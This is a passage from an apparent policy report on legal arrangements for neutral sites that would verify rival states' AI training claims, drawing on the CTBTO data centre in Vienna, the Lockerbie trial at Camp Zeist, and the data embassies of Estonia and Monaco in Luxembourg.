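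The Data Centre's computers produce a first automatic list of events about an hour and a half after real time and a second list after four hours, as Graham and Le Bras describe in *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics*. Analysts then check the results and issue a reviewed bulletin. Qorbani, Wang and colleagues count about 760,000 events in the bulletins over 25 years.

The Data Centre also filters out events that look natural or come from non-nuclear activity such as mining. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham expect this step to screen out about 32% of the events it processes. Another 35% are below magnitude 3.5, which is too small to consider, and 19% have too little data. The remaining 14% pass the filter, which means only that the software has not ruled them out.

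The Data Centre sends the data and its own products to the signatory states "for their assessment", and does not itself decide whether anyone has broken the treaty. Belgium's national data centre, for example, reviewed 463 sets of radioactive particle measurements in 2023, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Summary of activities in 2023*. It judged most of the flagged detections irrelevant and found no clear sign of a nuclear explosion in the rest. Not every state can do this work. CTBTO (2023) reported that around 2022 about a quarter of the signatories lacked a secure account, a national data centre or both, and the organisation has been trying to close the gap since.

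A dispute between the United States and China in February 2026 tested this division of labour. Christopher Yeaw, a senior American official, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion at China's test grounds in June 2020, and that the explosion was what one would expect from a nuclear test. China called the claim "entirely unfounded". Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, said that the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below the size that the network can reliably identify. He added that these data alone could not show the cause. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports all three statements.

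The Data Centre gave both sides the same measurements but could not end the argument. A referee for AI training could sometimes do better, because if A and B have fixed the order in which chips add numbers, a matrix multiplication has one correct answer, and the site can report whether A's answer matches it. Someone would still have to decide whether a mismatch came from cheating, a software bug or a broken chip. The Vienna practice suggests leaving that decision to A and B and limiting the site to a short factual report, so that the losing side would find it harder to accuse the staff of taking sides.

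The Data Centre, however, records the natural world rather than secrets handed over by members, and it shares its measurements with all 187 signatories. A trusted cluster would have to keep most of its data from everyone, including the states that paid for it. The Vienna centre is therefore a good precedent for a neutral register of hashes but a weak one for a building that holds A's weights.

### How Vienna operates without a treaty in force

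The test-ban treaty has never entered into force. All 44 states listed in its annex must ratify it first, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified. The signatories worked around this by setting up a Preparatory Commission in November 1996 to have the verification system ready by the time the treaty takes effect. The agreement with Austria treats the commission as an international organisation, so its premises are inviolable even though the permanent organisation does not yet exist.

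The commission has operated the network "provisionally" for decades, relying partly on separate agreements with the countries that host its stations. CTBTO reports that 50 of the 89 host countries have signed one, and that 42 of these agreements are in force. On-site inspections can't begin until the treaty enters into force, so for now the commission only runs training and exercises for them. The next large exercise, planned for Namibia in 2026, is the first since 2014.

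A and B could copy this arrangement by signing an AI agreement, setting up a preparatory body in Geneva or Vienna, and starting to collect hashes while their parliaments debate ratification. They should avoid a rule that lets any one of dozens of states delay the treaty.

The Vienna organization's communications network was available 96.6% of the time in 2025, against a target of 99.5%, largely because of long power cuts and maintenance at some stations. If a similar outage kept A's hashes from arriving, B might suspect that A was hiding a training run. The parties would need to agree beforehand how long a gap could last and what evidence would excuse it.

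### What a treaty body offers and what it costs

A treaty body, rather than rival states A and B, would own the building and the chips. This would make the site easier to trust and would also help protect it from seizure. A company with an unpaid judgment against A could not seize the servers as A's property, because A would not own them. Governments also know this kind of agreement well. Swiss officials have worked with CERN's since 1955 and Austrian officials with the CTBTO's since 1997, and A and B could borrow the best clauses from each.

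An international body takes time to set up. Austria offered to host the test-ban organisation and its data centre in August 1994 (Conference on Disarmament, *Letter dated 4 August 1994 from the Permanent Representative of Austria*, 1994). The seat agreement followed in March 1997, after the commission had first met in New York. *CTBT Moves to Vienna* (Johnson, 1997) recalls the "difficulties and disappointments" of that meeting. CERN's headquarters agreement came nearly two years after its founding treaty. Part of the delay came from negotiating the treaties, and two states setting up one small office might move faster. But they would also have more to argue about, since neither earlier body had to guard a member's most valuable software.

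The parties should not send any data before the protection takes effect, because backdating the agreement can't undo a search. CERN's agreement applied from a date five weeks before it was signed, and backdating of this kind can recover a tax payment made in the interim.

Membership would be awkward at any size. If A and B were the only members, either could block the budget or the choice of a director, and the site might stop working without anyone breaking a rule. More members would share the cost and could break a deadlock, but they would expect a say in how the site was run and perhaps access to its results. They might also put pressure on its staff. During the dispute over the alleged Chinese test, Russia's envoy in Vienna met Floyd and called the American accusations baseless, according to RIA Novosti's *В ОДВЗЯИ не подтвердили, что Китай испытывал ядерное оружие в 2020 году* (2026).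 Floyd said publicly that the data could not settle the matter, and nothing suggests that the meeting changed his position. A and B would both be paying the salary of the head of an AI verification body, who should expect similar visits from each of them.

The body would depend on its members' dues. In late 2025, the CTBTO's members froze its budget in cash terms for 2026 and 2027, which means a cut after inflation. Its staff have already kept some equipment running past its planned life and warn that they can't do so indefinitely. AI chips become outdated much faster than seismometers, so a site that missed one round of purchases might soon be unable to reproduce the calculations of newer chips. A state that wanted weaker checks could get them by voting for a tight budget.

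### Geneva in the AI diplomacy of 2026

Geneva became a regular meeting place for talks on AI in 2026. In February the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced that the city would host the next world summit on AI in 2027. He called Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). In July several thousand people from more than 170 countries came to the city for the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). A Swiss minister, Albert Rösti, spoke there for about 40 countries and asked for talks that gave a real role to participants other than governments.

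Preparations for the summit, on 21 and 22 June 2027, continued over the summer. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that the Federal Council set aside nearly 6 million francs and put Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of CERN, in charge. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) lists the two announced priorities as prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Neither is about checking limits on training, and hosting a two-day conference requires much less of a country than guarding a rival's model for years.

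Still, because of these events, Switzerland has officials who know the subject and a public reason to welcome an AI body, which would help with the "special interest" test in the Host State Act. The events do not show that Washington and Beijing would choose Switzerland. The two governments held their 2024 talks there, but their new dialogue is bilateral, and Switzerland's sanctions against Russia since 2022 have complicated its reputation for neutrality.

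## Second legal form: a single-purpose enclave, as for the Lockerbie trial at Camp Zeist

Two rival states with a single dispute to settle might not want a permanent institution. In 1998 the Netherlands agreed to lend Camp Zeist, a former air base near Utrecht, to a Scottish criminal court for the trial of two Libyans accused of blowing up an airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie. The court controlled the premises while the case lasted, and the Dutch government then got the base back. A host state could lend land for a verification site on similar terms, for one task and a limited time.

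### How a Scottish court came to sit in the Netherlands

A bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 on 21 December 1988 and killed 270 people. Three years later, Scottish and American prosecutors charged Abdelbaset al-Megrahi and Al-Amin Khalifa Fhimah, and the British and American governments demanded that Libya hand them over. Libya refused. Libyan law barred the extradition of its citizens, and Libya claimed the right to try the men itself under the Montreal Convention, a 1971 treaty on crimes against aircraft. But Britain and the United States would not give it the evidence it needed for a trial (Kamminga 1998, *Trial of Lockerbie Suspects before a Scottish Court in the Netherlands*).

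The UN Security Council backed the British and American demand. In 1992 it imposed sanctions on Libya's air links, arms purchases and diplomacy, and it tightened them the following year. *The Lockerbie "Extradition by Analogy" Agreement* (Arzt, 2002) reports a Libyan estimate that the sanctions cost the country $25 billion. Libya did not hand the two men over until 1999.

The idea of a neutral venue was several years old when the governments accepted it. Grant (1999), in *Scots law under the microscope*, traces it to a deal in January 1994 between Robert Black, a law professor in Edinburgh, and Ibrahim Legwell, then head of the Libyans' defence. They proposed that a panel of international judges, with a Scottish judge presiding, apply Scots law in a neutral country. Arzt cites an account that dates the idea to 1993 and credits the head of the defence team alone. Libya endorsed the idea, but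 Britain and the United States insisted on a trial in one of their own countries.

By 1998 that position was getting harder to maintain. African states were increasingly breaking the air embargo, the International Court of Justice had agreed to hear Libya's case against the two governments, and a new British government wanted to end the impasse. On 24 August Britain and the United States wrote to the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, offering a trial in the Netherlands "as an exceptional measure". Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, called the offer "take it or leave it". The court would be Scottish in every respect except that three Scottish judges would replace the jury.

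Three days later the Security Council adopted Resolution 1192 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it give binding orders to states. The resolution required Libya to deliver the two men and any evidence the court requested, required the Netherlands to detain the men on arrival, and provided for the sanctions to be suspended once they were there. On 18 September Britain and the Netherlands signed their treaty, which officials had drafted over three days in July.

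Persuading Libya took seven more months. It feared that American agents might seize the men once they left the country, and it did not want them to serve a sentence in Scotland. Annan flew to Libya in December, but Britain and the United States had barred him from negotiating, so he mostly carried questions and answers between the two sides. Nelson Mandela's government in South Africa and the Saudi royal family also sent envoys. In February 1999 Annan passed on written British assurances that the men would serve any sentence in Scotland, but that the United Nations could monitor their treatment and nobody would use them "to undermine the Libyan regime".

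On 5 April 1999 an aircraft supplied by Italy brought the two men to the Netherlands. They waived their right to contest extradition and were in Scottish custody by that evening. The trial opened on 3 May 2000, according to the University of Glasgow's *Daily Report from Camp Zeist* (2000). RFE/RL (2001) counted 85 days of hearings and 235 witnesses. On 31 January 2001 the judges convicted Megrahi and acquitted Fhimah. Five other judges heard Megrahi's appeal at Camp Zeist from October 2001 and rejected it on 14 March 2002.

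### What the treaty gave the court

The treaty, published by the Dutch government as *Verdrag tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en het Verenigd Koninkrijk van Groot-Brittannië* (Officiële bekendmakingen, 1998), did not transfer any territory. Dutch law still applied at Camp Zeist unless the treaty provided otherwise, although Andrew Hardie, Scotland's chief prosecutor at the time, described the base as a little part of Holland that was briefly Scotland.

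Article 5 barred Dutch officials from entering without the consent of the registrar, the court's representative in administrative matters. In a fire or other emergency, they could presume consent only if they could not reach the registrar or a deputy in time. A verification site could keep someone on call day and night so that officials could not claim they had been unable to ask.

Articles 5 and 8 made the court's property immune from search, seizure and legal process. Even if the court agreed to be sued, a creditor could not enforce a judgment against its assets. Article 9 protected all documents and materials "made available, belonging to or used by" the court, so the same wording would protect state A's weights as material made available to the site, whoever owned them. Article 11 let the court send coded messages and receive material in sealed bags that had the same protection as diplomatic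 bags. State A could send a checkpoint on disks in such a bag.

Article 6 let the court make any regulation it needed to do its work, and any Dutch law that contradicted the regulation did not apply on the premises. The Dutch government could object if it thought a regulation went too far, but the regulation stayed in force until the two sides settled the dispute. If a host country passed a law requiring every data centre to give the national cybersecurity agency remote access, a verification site with the same power could prohibit that access, and the prohibition would stand while the host contested it.

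A dispute over the court's regulations could last indefinitely, because Article 28 provided only for "consultation and negotiation" between the two governments, with no deadline or arbitrator. That helped the court. The same terms would have helped the Netherlands if it had invoked Article 26, which preserved its right to take whatever measures "it may consider necessary" to protect its national security. The Dutch did not have to warn the court first or consult it afterwards. If they had sent soldiers into Camp Zeist and cited Article 26, Britain could only have negotiated for their withdrawal.

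Another clause, in Article 19, required the court to observe the host's security directives. Such a directive might order everyone out of the building after a bomb threat, which at a verification site would leave the machines unattended with A's weights in them. A and B would need to agree with the host that nobody could order an evacuation before the staff had erased the machines, except when lives were in immediate danger.

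Under Article 7, the Dutch were fully responsible for security outside the fence, and their police could keep order inside if the registrar asked. The article also let the court have its own armed staff, as long as the registrar gave the Dutch their names and the serial numbers of their guns. Article 12 required the authorities to secure electricity, water and other services, and to treat the court like an essential government agency if supplies failed. A host could give a verification site the same terms, with guards from both A and B inside the fence.

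Under Article 24, Britain paid all the costs, including the host's. Before each quarter, it deposited the amount that the Dutch justice ministry expected to spend. Aust writes in *Lockerbie* (2000) that the United States agreed to pay a substantial part because the plan was a joint one. Arzt puts the trial and appeal at about $106 million, including $16 million to convert the base but excluding the much larger cost of preparing and prosecuting the case. For a verification site with a fixed lifetime, A and B could pay the whole budget into an account before the site opened, so that neither could weaken the checks later by withholding money.

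### How the treaty would have ended

The treaty was to last one year from its entry into force, and the two governments could extend it by agreement. It would end automatically the day after the trial and any appeals ended. If both governments concluded, after consulting the UN Secretary-General, that there was no reasonable prospect of a trial, it would end seven days later.

The treaty's short term made it quicker to adopt. According to the notes printed with it in Officiële bekendmakingen, the treaty did not need the Dutch parliament's approval for its first year. Five days after signing, the government sent parliament a bill to approve the treaty and any extension. Britain also had a faster route. Grant explains that it authorised the court through an order under the United Nations Act of 1946, which exists to carry out binding requests from the Security Council. A and B might find a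 host with a similar rule for short treaties, but they could not count on the Council to make a binding request.

A one-year term also carries the risk that the agreement will expire too early. The two Libyans arrived in April 1999 and the appeal ended almost three years later, so the governments had to extend the treaty, as Aust notes. Each extension needed Dutch consent. At a verification site, a host under pressure could let the agreement expire halfway through a check without breaking any promise. The agreement should therefore last until the check is finished, with a distant final date in case one side tries to prolong the check.

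The treaty's automatic ending would also need changing. At Camp Zeist, the provisions needed for an orderly shutdown, including the one for transferring a convicted man to Britain, survived the end of the treaty, but the treaty did not specify whether the premises stayed inviolable. If a verification site lost its inviolability the day after it announced a result, any weights still in its machines would be in an ordinary building under the host's law. It would be safer for the site to erase its machines and have inspectors from A and B confirm the erasure before it announced the result.

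### One dispute in place of one trial

If B doubts what A has declared about one training run, A, B and a host state could sign a treaty for that dispute alone. The site would follow an agreed protocol in place of Scots law. The protocol would set out what program the referee runs, how the chips must add numbers, how the states choose the training steps to check, and who may enter each room. Scottish judges could rely on a long-established legal system for questions the treaty didn't cover. A and B would be writing most of their rules for the first time, so they would also need to agree on who could decide such questions.

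The treaty's rules for the accused could be adapted for data. Article 16 stopped Britain from moving the two men to its own territory, except to serve a sentence there or, with their written agreement, to face a jury. If they were acquitted, they were free to go home. A verification treaty could forbid the site from sending A's weights to B and require it to return or erase them after the check. These rules would be harder to enforce than those for the men, because A could get every disk back and still not know whether anyone had copied the weights.

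A site would also need to bring in experts whom one of the parties might want arrested. Witnesses at Camp Zeist were immune from arrest by the Dutch for anything they had done before entering the country, and they had up to 15 days to leave once the court no longer needed them. Similar protection could matter if B had indicted one of A's chip engineers for theft and had an extradition treaty with the host.

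Setting up a site after a dispute began would take time. The Lockerbie trial opened 13 months after the accused arrived. The check itself might take only about two weeks, as in the earlier example, where 1,000 chips repeat a 0.1% sample of a large run. But someone would first have to obtain the chips, shield the rooms against stray signals and let both sides inspect everything. Meanwhile, A could train another model. The parties could shorten the delay by preparing the building in advance and leaving it empty.

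A site set up for one dispute also depends on records that someone else has kept. To test A's account of its training run, the referee needs hashes that A handed over at the time of the run, so a register must exist before the dispute starts. A permanent body is better suited to keeping that register. Alternatively, A and B could keep the enclave open for as long as their AI agreement lasted, perhaps five years at a time. The enclave could then hold the register too, but it would need permanent staff and renewed consent from the host, so it would lose much of the simplicity of Camp Zeist.

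### Why A and B could not simply copy the arrangement

Britain, one of Libya's two accusers, ran the court at Camp Zeist. The judges, the law and the prison where the men would serve any sentence were all British. The treaty also favoured the prosecution in smaller ways. Prosecutors had full diplomatic immunity and could send coded messages, while defence lawyers were protected only for their work on the case and their papers. Libya accepted these terms after years of sanctions. It is hard to imagine the United States or China sending its best model to a site that the other ran under its own law, so A and B would need equal control and privileges at a verification site.

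The host was also an ally of that side, since Britain and the Netherlands both belonged to the European Union and NATO. The Dutch had little reason to raid a British court, and a raid would not have gained them much because the prosecution was going to present its evidence in public anyway. This may be why Britain could accept a treaty with an open-ended security exception and no arbitration. A and B should not rely on the same goodwill, because they would be asking a country close to neither of them to guard something extremely valuable.

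Libya did not sign the treaty, so if Britain had taken the accused to London before the trial, only the Netherlands could have complained of a breach. The assurances Libya received were in the letter from Annan, which Arzt considers to have had no legal force. The United States had proposed the trial jointly with Britain but did not sign the treaty either. Klip (1999) observes in *Lockerbie Trial in the Netherlands* that the United States was therefore not bound by the outcome.

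A and B could fix this by making the host treaty a three-way agreement. Each would then have its own right to complain if the host broke a promise, which neither would have under a headquarters agreement like CERN's. This is an advantage of an enclave over an international body, and it would be greater if the treaty also provided for quick arbitration.

The Security Council's support is the hardest part to reproduce. Its resolution legally required Libya to deliver the suspects and every other state to cooperate. According to Annan's letter, bringing back the suspended sanctions would take nine votes, including those of all the permanent members. The United States and China are permanent members, so either could veto a resolution ordering it to hand over training records. A verification site would therefore depend on the parties' continuing consent. The agreement could at least say in advance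 that a state fails the check if it refuses to send the selected data.

Even with the Council's backing, the judges could order the arrest of a reluctant witness only in Britain. Some workers at Malta's airport refused to testify, and Arzt thinks their absence may have hurt the case against Fhimah, who had been the Libyan airline's station manager there. A verification site would have the same limitation. Its staff could report that some data were missing, but they would have no authority to retrieve them from outside the site.

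### Whether people trusted the verdict

The neutral venue made the trial possible but did not end the argument over who bombed the aircraft. The Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had promised to accept the verdict, but afterwards he said he had evidence of Megrahi's innocence that would leave the judges to choose between suicide, resignation and admitting the truth, though he never produced it. Black, who had helped to devise the neutral venue, told the BBC that the prosecution had "a very, very weak circumstantial case", according to Green Left's *'A spectacular miscarriage of justice'*.

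The most detailed criticism came from Hans Köchler, one of the international observers whom Annan had nominated under Resolution 1192. In *Unfair Trial*, he praises the Scottish staff for their care and professionalism and says that conditions in the prison met international standards, but he concludes that the trial as a whole "was not fair". He objects to who was in the courtroom, what evidence was kept out, and how the judges reasoned, but makes no complaint about the Dutch hosts.

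Two American state prosecutors sat beside the Scottish prosecution team throughout the trial, passing documents and talking to them, although they were not on any official list of the court's officers. Köchler thought they looked like supervisors. A Libyan lawyer sat with the defence. He had held high office in his government and had represented it at the International Court of Justice. Köchler considered his presence less serious, but thought the presence of both the Americans and the Libyan lawyer gave the trial a political character.

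Köchler also describes a dispute over CIA cables about a key prosecution witness, Abdul Majid Giaka, a Libyan double agent. The prosecution first dismissed the cables as "not relevant". After the defence pressed for them, the prosecution released some, which turned out to be highly relevant, but the court never saw the rest. An unnamed foreign government also never supplied documents it held that bore on the defence's alternative explanation of the bombing.

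Finally, Köchler found the split verdict inconsistent, because the prosecution had originally accused the two men of acting together. The acquittal could equally be a sign of independence, since one might expect judges under political orders to convict both. Köchler's suggestion that politics determined the outcome is a cautiously worded inference. His account of the unlisted officials and the missing cables is stronger evidence, because it describes things he saw or that came up in open court.

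The British government replied that the observers were not UN observers and did not have the task of reporting to the Secretary-General. According to UK Parliament's *Lockerbie trial*, it said that Köchler had written in a private capacity and appeared to have misunderstood parts of the criminal procedure, but it did not say which parts. Köchler agreed, in his *Statement by Dr. Hans Koechler* (2001), that the report was his personal opinion. Arzt rejects the idea of a show trial and points out that Scottish rules favour defendants in several ways, such as by barring conviction on evidence from a single source.

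JURIST's *UN Lockerbie trial observer urges probe of UK-US Pan Am 103 investigation* (2007) reports that in June 2007 the Scottish Criminal Cases Review Commission, which examines possible wrongful convictions, sent Megrahi's case back for a new appeal after finding six grounds for a possible miscarriage of justice. The commission did not find him innocent. Megrahi dropped the appeal in 2009, when the authorities let him return to Libya to die. Lord Lester, one of his lawyers in an unsuccessful claim at the European Court of Human Rights, called this a misfortune in a letter to The Times, reprinted with Köchler's report. He thought a hearing could have cleared Megrahi's name and that the bereaved families deserved one too.

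The two sides also disagreed about what Libya had earned by cooperating. Mandela complained after the verdict that Britain and the United States had "moved the goal posts" by keeping the sanctions suspended instead of lifting them. Arzt replies that the resolutions and the letter from Annan had promised only suspension. An AI agreement would have to be equally precise about what happens when a training claim passes the check, though Camp Zeist suggests that even precise wording may not prevent such a complaint.

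A referee for AI training would avoid some of these problems. It would not have to decide whether a shopkeeper had correctly recognised a customer, as the judges at Camp Zeist had to. If A had handed over hashes of its records in advance, B would notice if a record went missing, whereas the defence at Camp Zeist had to fight to learn what was in the CIA cables. But the referee might still have to leave out evidence that B had obtained by spying and did not want to reveal, and people who distrusted the result could point to that gap.

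The observers' position would be easier to improve. Resolution 1192 did not define their duties, so Köchler had to decide what to examine, and the British government could later say that reporting to the Secretary-General was not part of their task. A verification treaty could state whom the observers report to and what they must check. They could watch the random draw of training steps, inspect the seals on the equipment and keep a public list of everyone who entered the building, all without seeing A's weights.

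## Third legal form: a data embassy, as Estonia has in Luxembourg

The treaties for CERN and Camp Zeist protect a laboratory and a courtroom, along with any computers inside. In 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg signed a treaty specifically for servers. It lets Estonia keep copies of its most important records in a Luxembourg data centre, in a room that local police may not enter without Estonia's approval. The two governments call this a data embassy, and it seems to have been the world's first.

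State A or state B could ask a host country for similar terms. But Estonia and Luxembourg wrote their treaty for one guest state that trusts its host, while a verification site would have two guest states that distrust each other.

### Why Estonia wanted servers abroad

In 2007 a 22-day wave of cyberattacks disrupted many of Estonia's public and commercial services. UA.News' *Estonia prepares public services to operate from abroad in case of occupation* reports that the Estonian authorities later linked the attacks to Russia. At one point 58 websites were down, including those of the government, most newspapers and several banks. Estonia lost no information, but luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg* says the attacks gave "considerable impetus" to the idea of keeping the state's data abroad.

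Estonia had more at risk than most countries because it had replaced so much of its paperwork with digital records. If an invader destroyed the data centres, a family might struggle to prove it owned its house.

A copy in a commercial cloud could also have survived an invasion. But Patrick Houtsch, who runs Luxembourg's government IT centre, told Euronews (2019) that a public cloud could not have offered the same guarantees about the data's protection and location. Jüri Ratas, then Estonia's prime minister, said his government had considered several countries and chosen Luxembourg for its infrastructure (EUobserver's *Estonia picks Luxembourg for 'ultimate backup'*).

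Luxembourg wanted to be known as a safe place for data. Xavier Bettel, who signed the treaty as prime minister, has said that the country does not host data for money, and that hosting helps to attract companies (Antena 3's *Țara care trăiește pe un hard-disk*). Raiding the data embassy would damage that reputation. Luxembourg and Estonia are also allies in the European Union and NATO, so neither expected the treaty to face the strain that A and B would put on it.

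### Why the Vienna Convention was not enough

The preamble to Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg says that the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the main treaty on embassies, is "not sufficient to set a legal framework" for hosting data. It does not explain why, but the likely reason is that the Convention protects diplomatic missions, including their diplomats, buildings and papers. A server room has no diplomatic staff and is not used for diplomacy, so a court might not treat it as part of a mission.

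Luxembourg's parliament, the Chambre des Députés, published the treaty with the government's explanation in *Projet de loi 7185* (2017). The government states that the data centre is not legally an embassy and that the Vienna Convention does not apply to it, although many of the privileges are modelled on the Convention's. Estonia rents the room, and Luxembourg's law applies wherever international and European law leave a gap. The treaty therefore does not support the description on the government's public website, luxembourg.public.lu, of data embassies as "sovereign territory" of the country that owns the data.

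The government also notes that the agreement gives no immunity to people. This matters little for a backup that people rarely need to visit. But at a verification site, the host's police could arrest A's engineer on the way to work, whereas CERN's staff and the witnesses at Camp Zeist had at least some protection. A could avoid this by appointing diplomats from its ordinary embassy as its representatives at the site, who would have their own immunity, though the host could expel them, as it can any diplomat.

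### What the treaty protects

Article 3 exempts the premises from search, requisition, attachment and execution. No Luxembourg official may enter without the approval of Estonia's authorised representative. In a fire or other dangerous emergency, officials may presume approval. They do not have to try to reach Estonia first or leave when asked. By comparison, the Dutch had to try to reach the registrar at Camp Zeist first, and the Austrians must leave the test-ban organisation in Vienna when asked.

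The protected premises cover only the "dedicated data centre space" that Estonia rents, not the generators and cooling plant elsewhere in the building. Luxembourg has to provide the room in full working condition, but an official with a bad motive could still switch off its power without entering the room.

Under Article 4, Luxembourg must protect the premises from intrusion as strongly as it protects itself. The government says this means meeting NATO's standards for physical security. The protection is limited by the host's own defences, so a small country that has never had to keep out A's or B's intelligence services might honour its promise and still fail to stop them.

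Article 5 makes the equipment immune from "every form of legal process". It treats whatever Estonia installs to run the data centre as Estonian property, but Article 1 defines the equipment as assets that Estonia owns. If state A installed chips that belonged to one of its AI companies, a creditor of the company could argue that the chips are not immune because state A does not own them. The company could not avoid this problem by renting the room itself, because the parliamentary minutes record that private firms cannot have this privilege.

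Article 6 treats all data that Estonia stores in the premises as Estonian state archives, whoever created them, and makes those archives inviolable. It covers computer data much more clearly than CERN's agreement, which never defines "document". Estonia may use any code or encryption and may send disks by diplomatic courier. Luxembourg may not censor or restrict the site's communications, or compromise their confidentiality. A's weights would qualify as archives once A stored them there. It is less clear whether numbers held briefly in a chip's working memory would qualify, although nobody could lawfully enter the room to read them.

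Article 7 forbids Estonia to use the premises in ways incompatible with the agreement's purpose, which is to host Estonian data and information systems. A suspected breach does not give Luxembourg a right to enter and inspect the premises. A verification treaty would need to define its purpose more narrowly, for example by allowing the chips to run the agreed checks but forbidding A to train new models on them.

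The agreement has no general security exception like those for CERN and Camp Zeist. If Luxembourg sent in police without an emergency and claimed that national security required it, Estonia could take the case to arbitration under Article 8. Each side has two months to name an arbitrator. If the tribunal is still incomplete after three months, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make the missing appointments. This is faster than the Austrian timetable, and the tribunal's decision is binding, but it would come too late to stop someone copying A's model.

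The parliamentary file predates the site's opening, so its comments on these articles are the government's reading, not a judge's. A court would be interpreting a type of agreement with few precedents.

### When the agreement ends

Under Article 10, either government can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then hand the archives and equipment to Estonia's authorised representative and to nobody else. If that person cannot be identified, Luxembourg must protect the archives and equipment as it protects its own archives until it can give them to a legal representative of Estonia.

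This clause would be useful if Russia occupied Estonia and installed a government that demanded the servers. However, the treaty does not specify how to determine who legally represents Estonia, so Luxembourg would probably have to decide.

The clause would work well for a register of hashes, but it could be dangerous for a trusted cluster, because a coup in A might leave the host in charge of A's best AI model for years while two governments claimed it. Estonia wants its records to survive a catastrophe at home, whereas A would probably prefer to have its weights deleted.

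### What the site holds and runs

Estonia's government cloud has had an extension in Luxembourg since 2018, according to luxembourg.public.lu. Officials were still moving databases there in June 2019, when Euronews reported that six more would follow by September. The plan was to store ten strategic datasets there, with regular backups, according to e-Estonia (2020). The datasets include the population, land and business registers and the state gazette, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation.

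So far the site has mainly stored copies. Before the launch, ERR News' *National audit office identifies weaknesses in critical database care* reported that the site would hold only backups at first, and that the government wanted it to be able to run services later if a data centre in Estonia were destroyed. In November 2026 Estonia was still working towards that. 24hod.sk's *Aj keby Rusko obsadilo celú krajinu, digitálny štát má fungovať ďalej* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, describes the existing system as mainly a protection against data loss. Under a new plan, officials could keep providing services from Luxembourg and other places in Europe, partly on software built for Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. The 2017 treaty covers only the room in Luxembourg, so anything in a commercial data centre elsewhere would need separate protection.

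Luxembourg's parliamentary report says an online attack on the site is unlikely because the site would have no connection to the internet. But Estonia sends its backups there electronically, over what ERR News calls a data exchange channel. Both accounts can be true if Estonia uses a private line. Serving the public from the site would require more connections, and each one would give attackers another way in.

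Allan Allmere, the Estonian official who led the project, told Politico that nobody can delete the data remotely. The copies in Luxembourg would survive even if someone held a gun to his head or seized the server rooms in Estonia (Antena 3). A register of hashes would need the same protection, because a state that had cheated might want to erase its old commitments. But a trusted cluster needs remote deletion, because the parties may want to wipe it within seconds if the host's police break in. It would therefore be sensible to keep the register and the cluster on separate machines.

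### Monaco's version

Monaco covers about two square kilometres, too small an area to hold two data centres a safe distance apart. It signed an agreement with Luxembourg in July 2021, and Luxembourg now hosts a "digital twin" of Monaco's government cloud. The agreement's text, in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi No 7957* (2022), follows the Estonian treaty in outline but differs in ways that would matter to A and B.

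| Subject | Estonia, 2017 | Monaco, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Immune from every form of legal process | Immune from execution |
| Entry | Luxembourg officials need Estonia's approval | Only Monaco's representatives, agents and judicial authorities have access, and foreign officials also need its consent |
| Remote seizure of data | No specific clause | Luxembourg officials need Monaco's consent |
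| Equipment in transit | No specific clause | Luxembourg treats it like a diplomatic bag |
| Sale of the premises | No clause | Six months' notice, except in an emergency |
| Disputes | Negotiation, then arbitration | A joint commission, then arbitration |
| Ending the agreement | 24 months' notice | 12 months' notice |

The clause on remote seizure is probably the most useful addition for a verification site. Without it, a prosecutor might argue that copying data over a network did not count as entering the premises. But it binds only Luxembourg's authorities, so it would not stop B's hackers. Monaco's agreement also bans intercepting its communications "for administrative or judicial purposes" (in translation). A and B should ask for wording that also names the intelligence services, so that nobody can claim the ban does not cover them.

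The rule on equipment would stop the host from holding a spare part at customs. Notice of a sale matters because the building belongs to LuxConnect, a company in which Luxembourg has a majority stake. If a host sold such a company to an investor from B, A would have six months to react.

One of the new clauses lets Monaco's judicial authorities enter the premises. This makes sense for Monaco's own data but would be harmful at a shared site. If A had that right, one of its courts could order investigators to collect the log of a failed check.

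If Luxembourg loses an arbitration and ignores the result, Monaco can also suspend all or part of the agreement. That would be little help to a guest that mainly wants to keep the agreement in force.

The process was slow even though there was a model to copy. Monaco and Luxembourg signed a declaration of intent in December 2018, and Luxembourg published its approval of the treaty in December 2022, according to the parliamentary file (Chambre des Députés). Gouvernement Princier de Monaco's *The Principality and the Grand Duchy Linked by a New Bilateral Agreement* (2021) announced that the site had "officially launched" on the day the two governments signed the treaty, but the treaty could not take effect until both had completed their approvals.

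### Protection by statute in Bahrain and Saudi Arabia

A host can also offer protection through its own legislation. A 2018 Bahraini law allows foreign states' laws to apply to data in designated cloud centres in Bahrain, subject to case-by-case approval. Data there can remain under Swiss law, for example, according to *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), a World Economic Forum white paper written with the consultancy Bain & Company.

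Saudi Arabia has drafted a Global AI Hub Law that would allow three kinds of site. A private hub would be a dedicated facility under the guest country's law alone. In an extended hub, an operator or its customers could run work under the guest country's law. A virtual hub would be a shared facility where foreign work stayed under a foreign state's legal authority. Depending on its type, a hub would need an agreement between governments or a regulator's approval. The law was still a draft when the World Economic Forum described it in May 2026.

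These laws mainly settle which country's law applies to the data, which is separate from whether the data is inviolable. If A's law governed a machine that checked A's training claims, A's parliament could pass a law ordering the operator to delete the results. B would be unlikely to accept that, and A would object to B's law for the same reason. The two states would need rules that neither could change alone.

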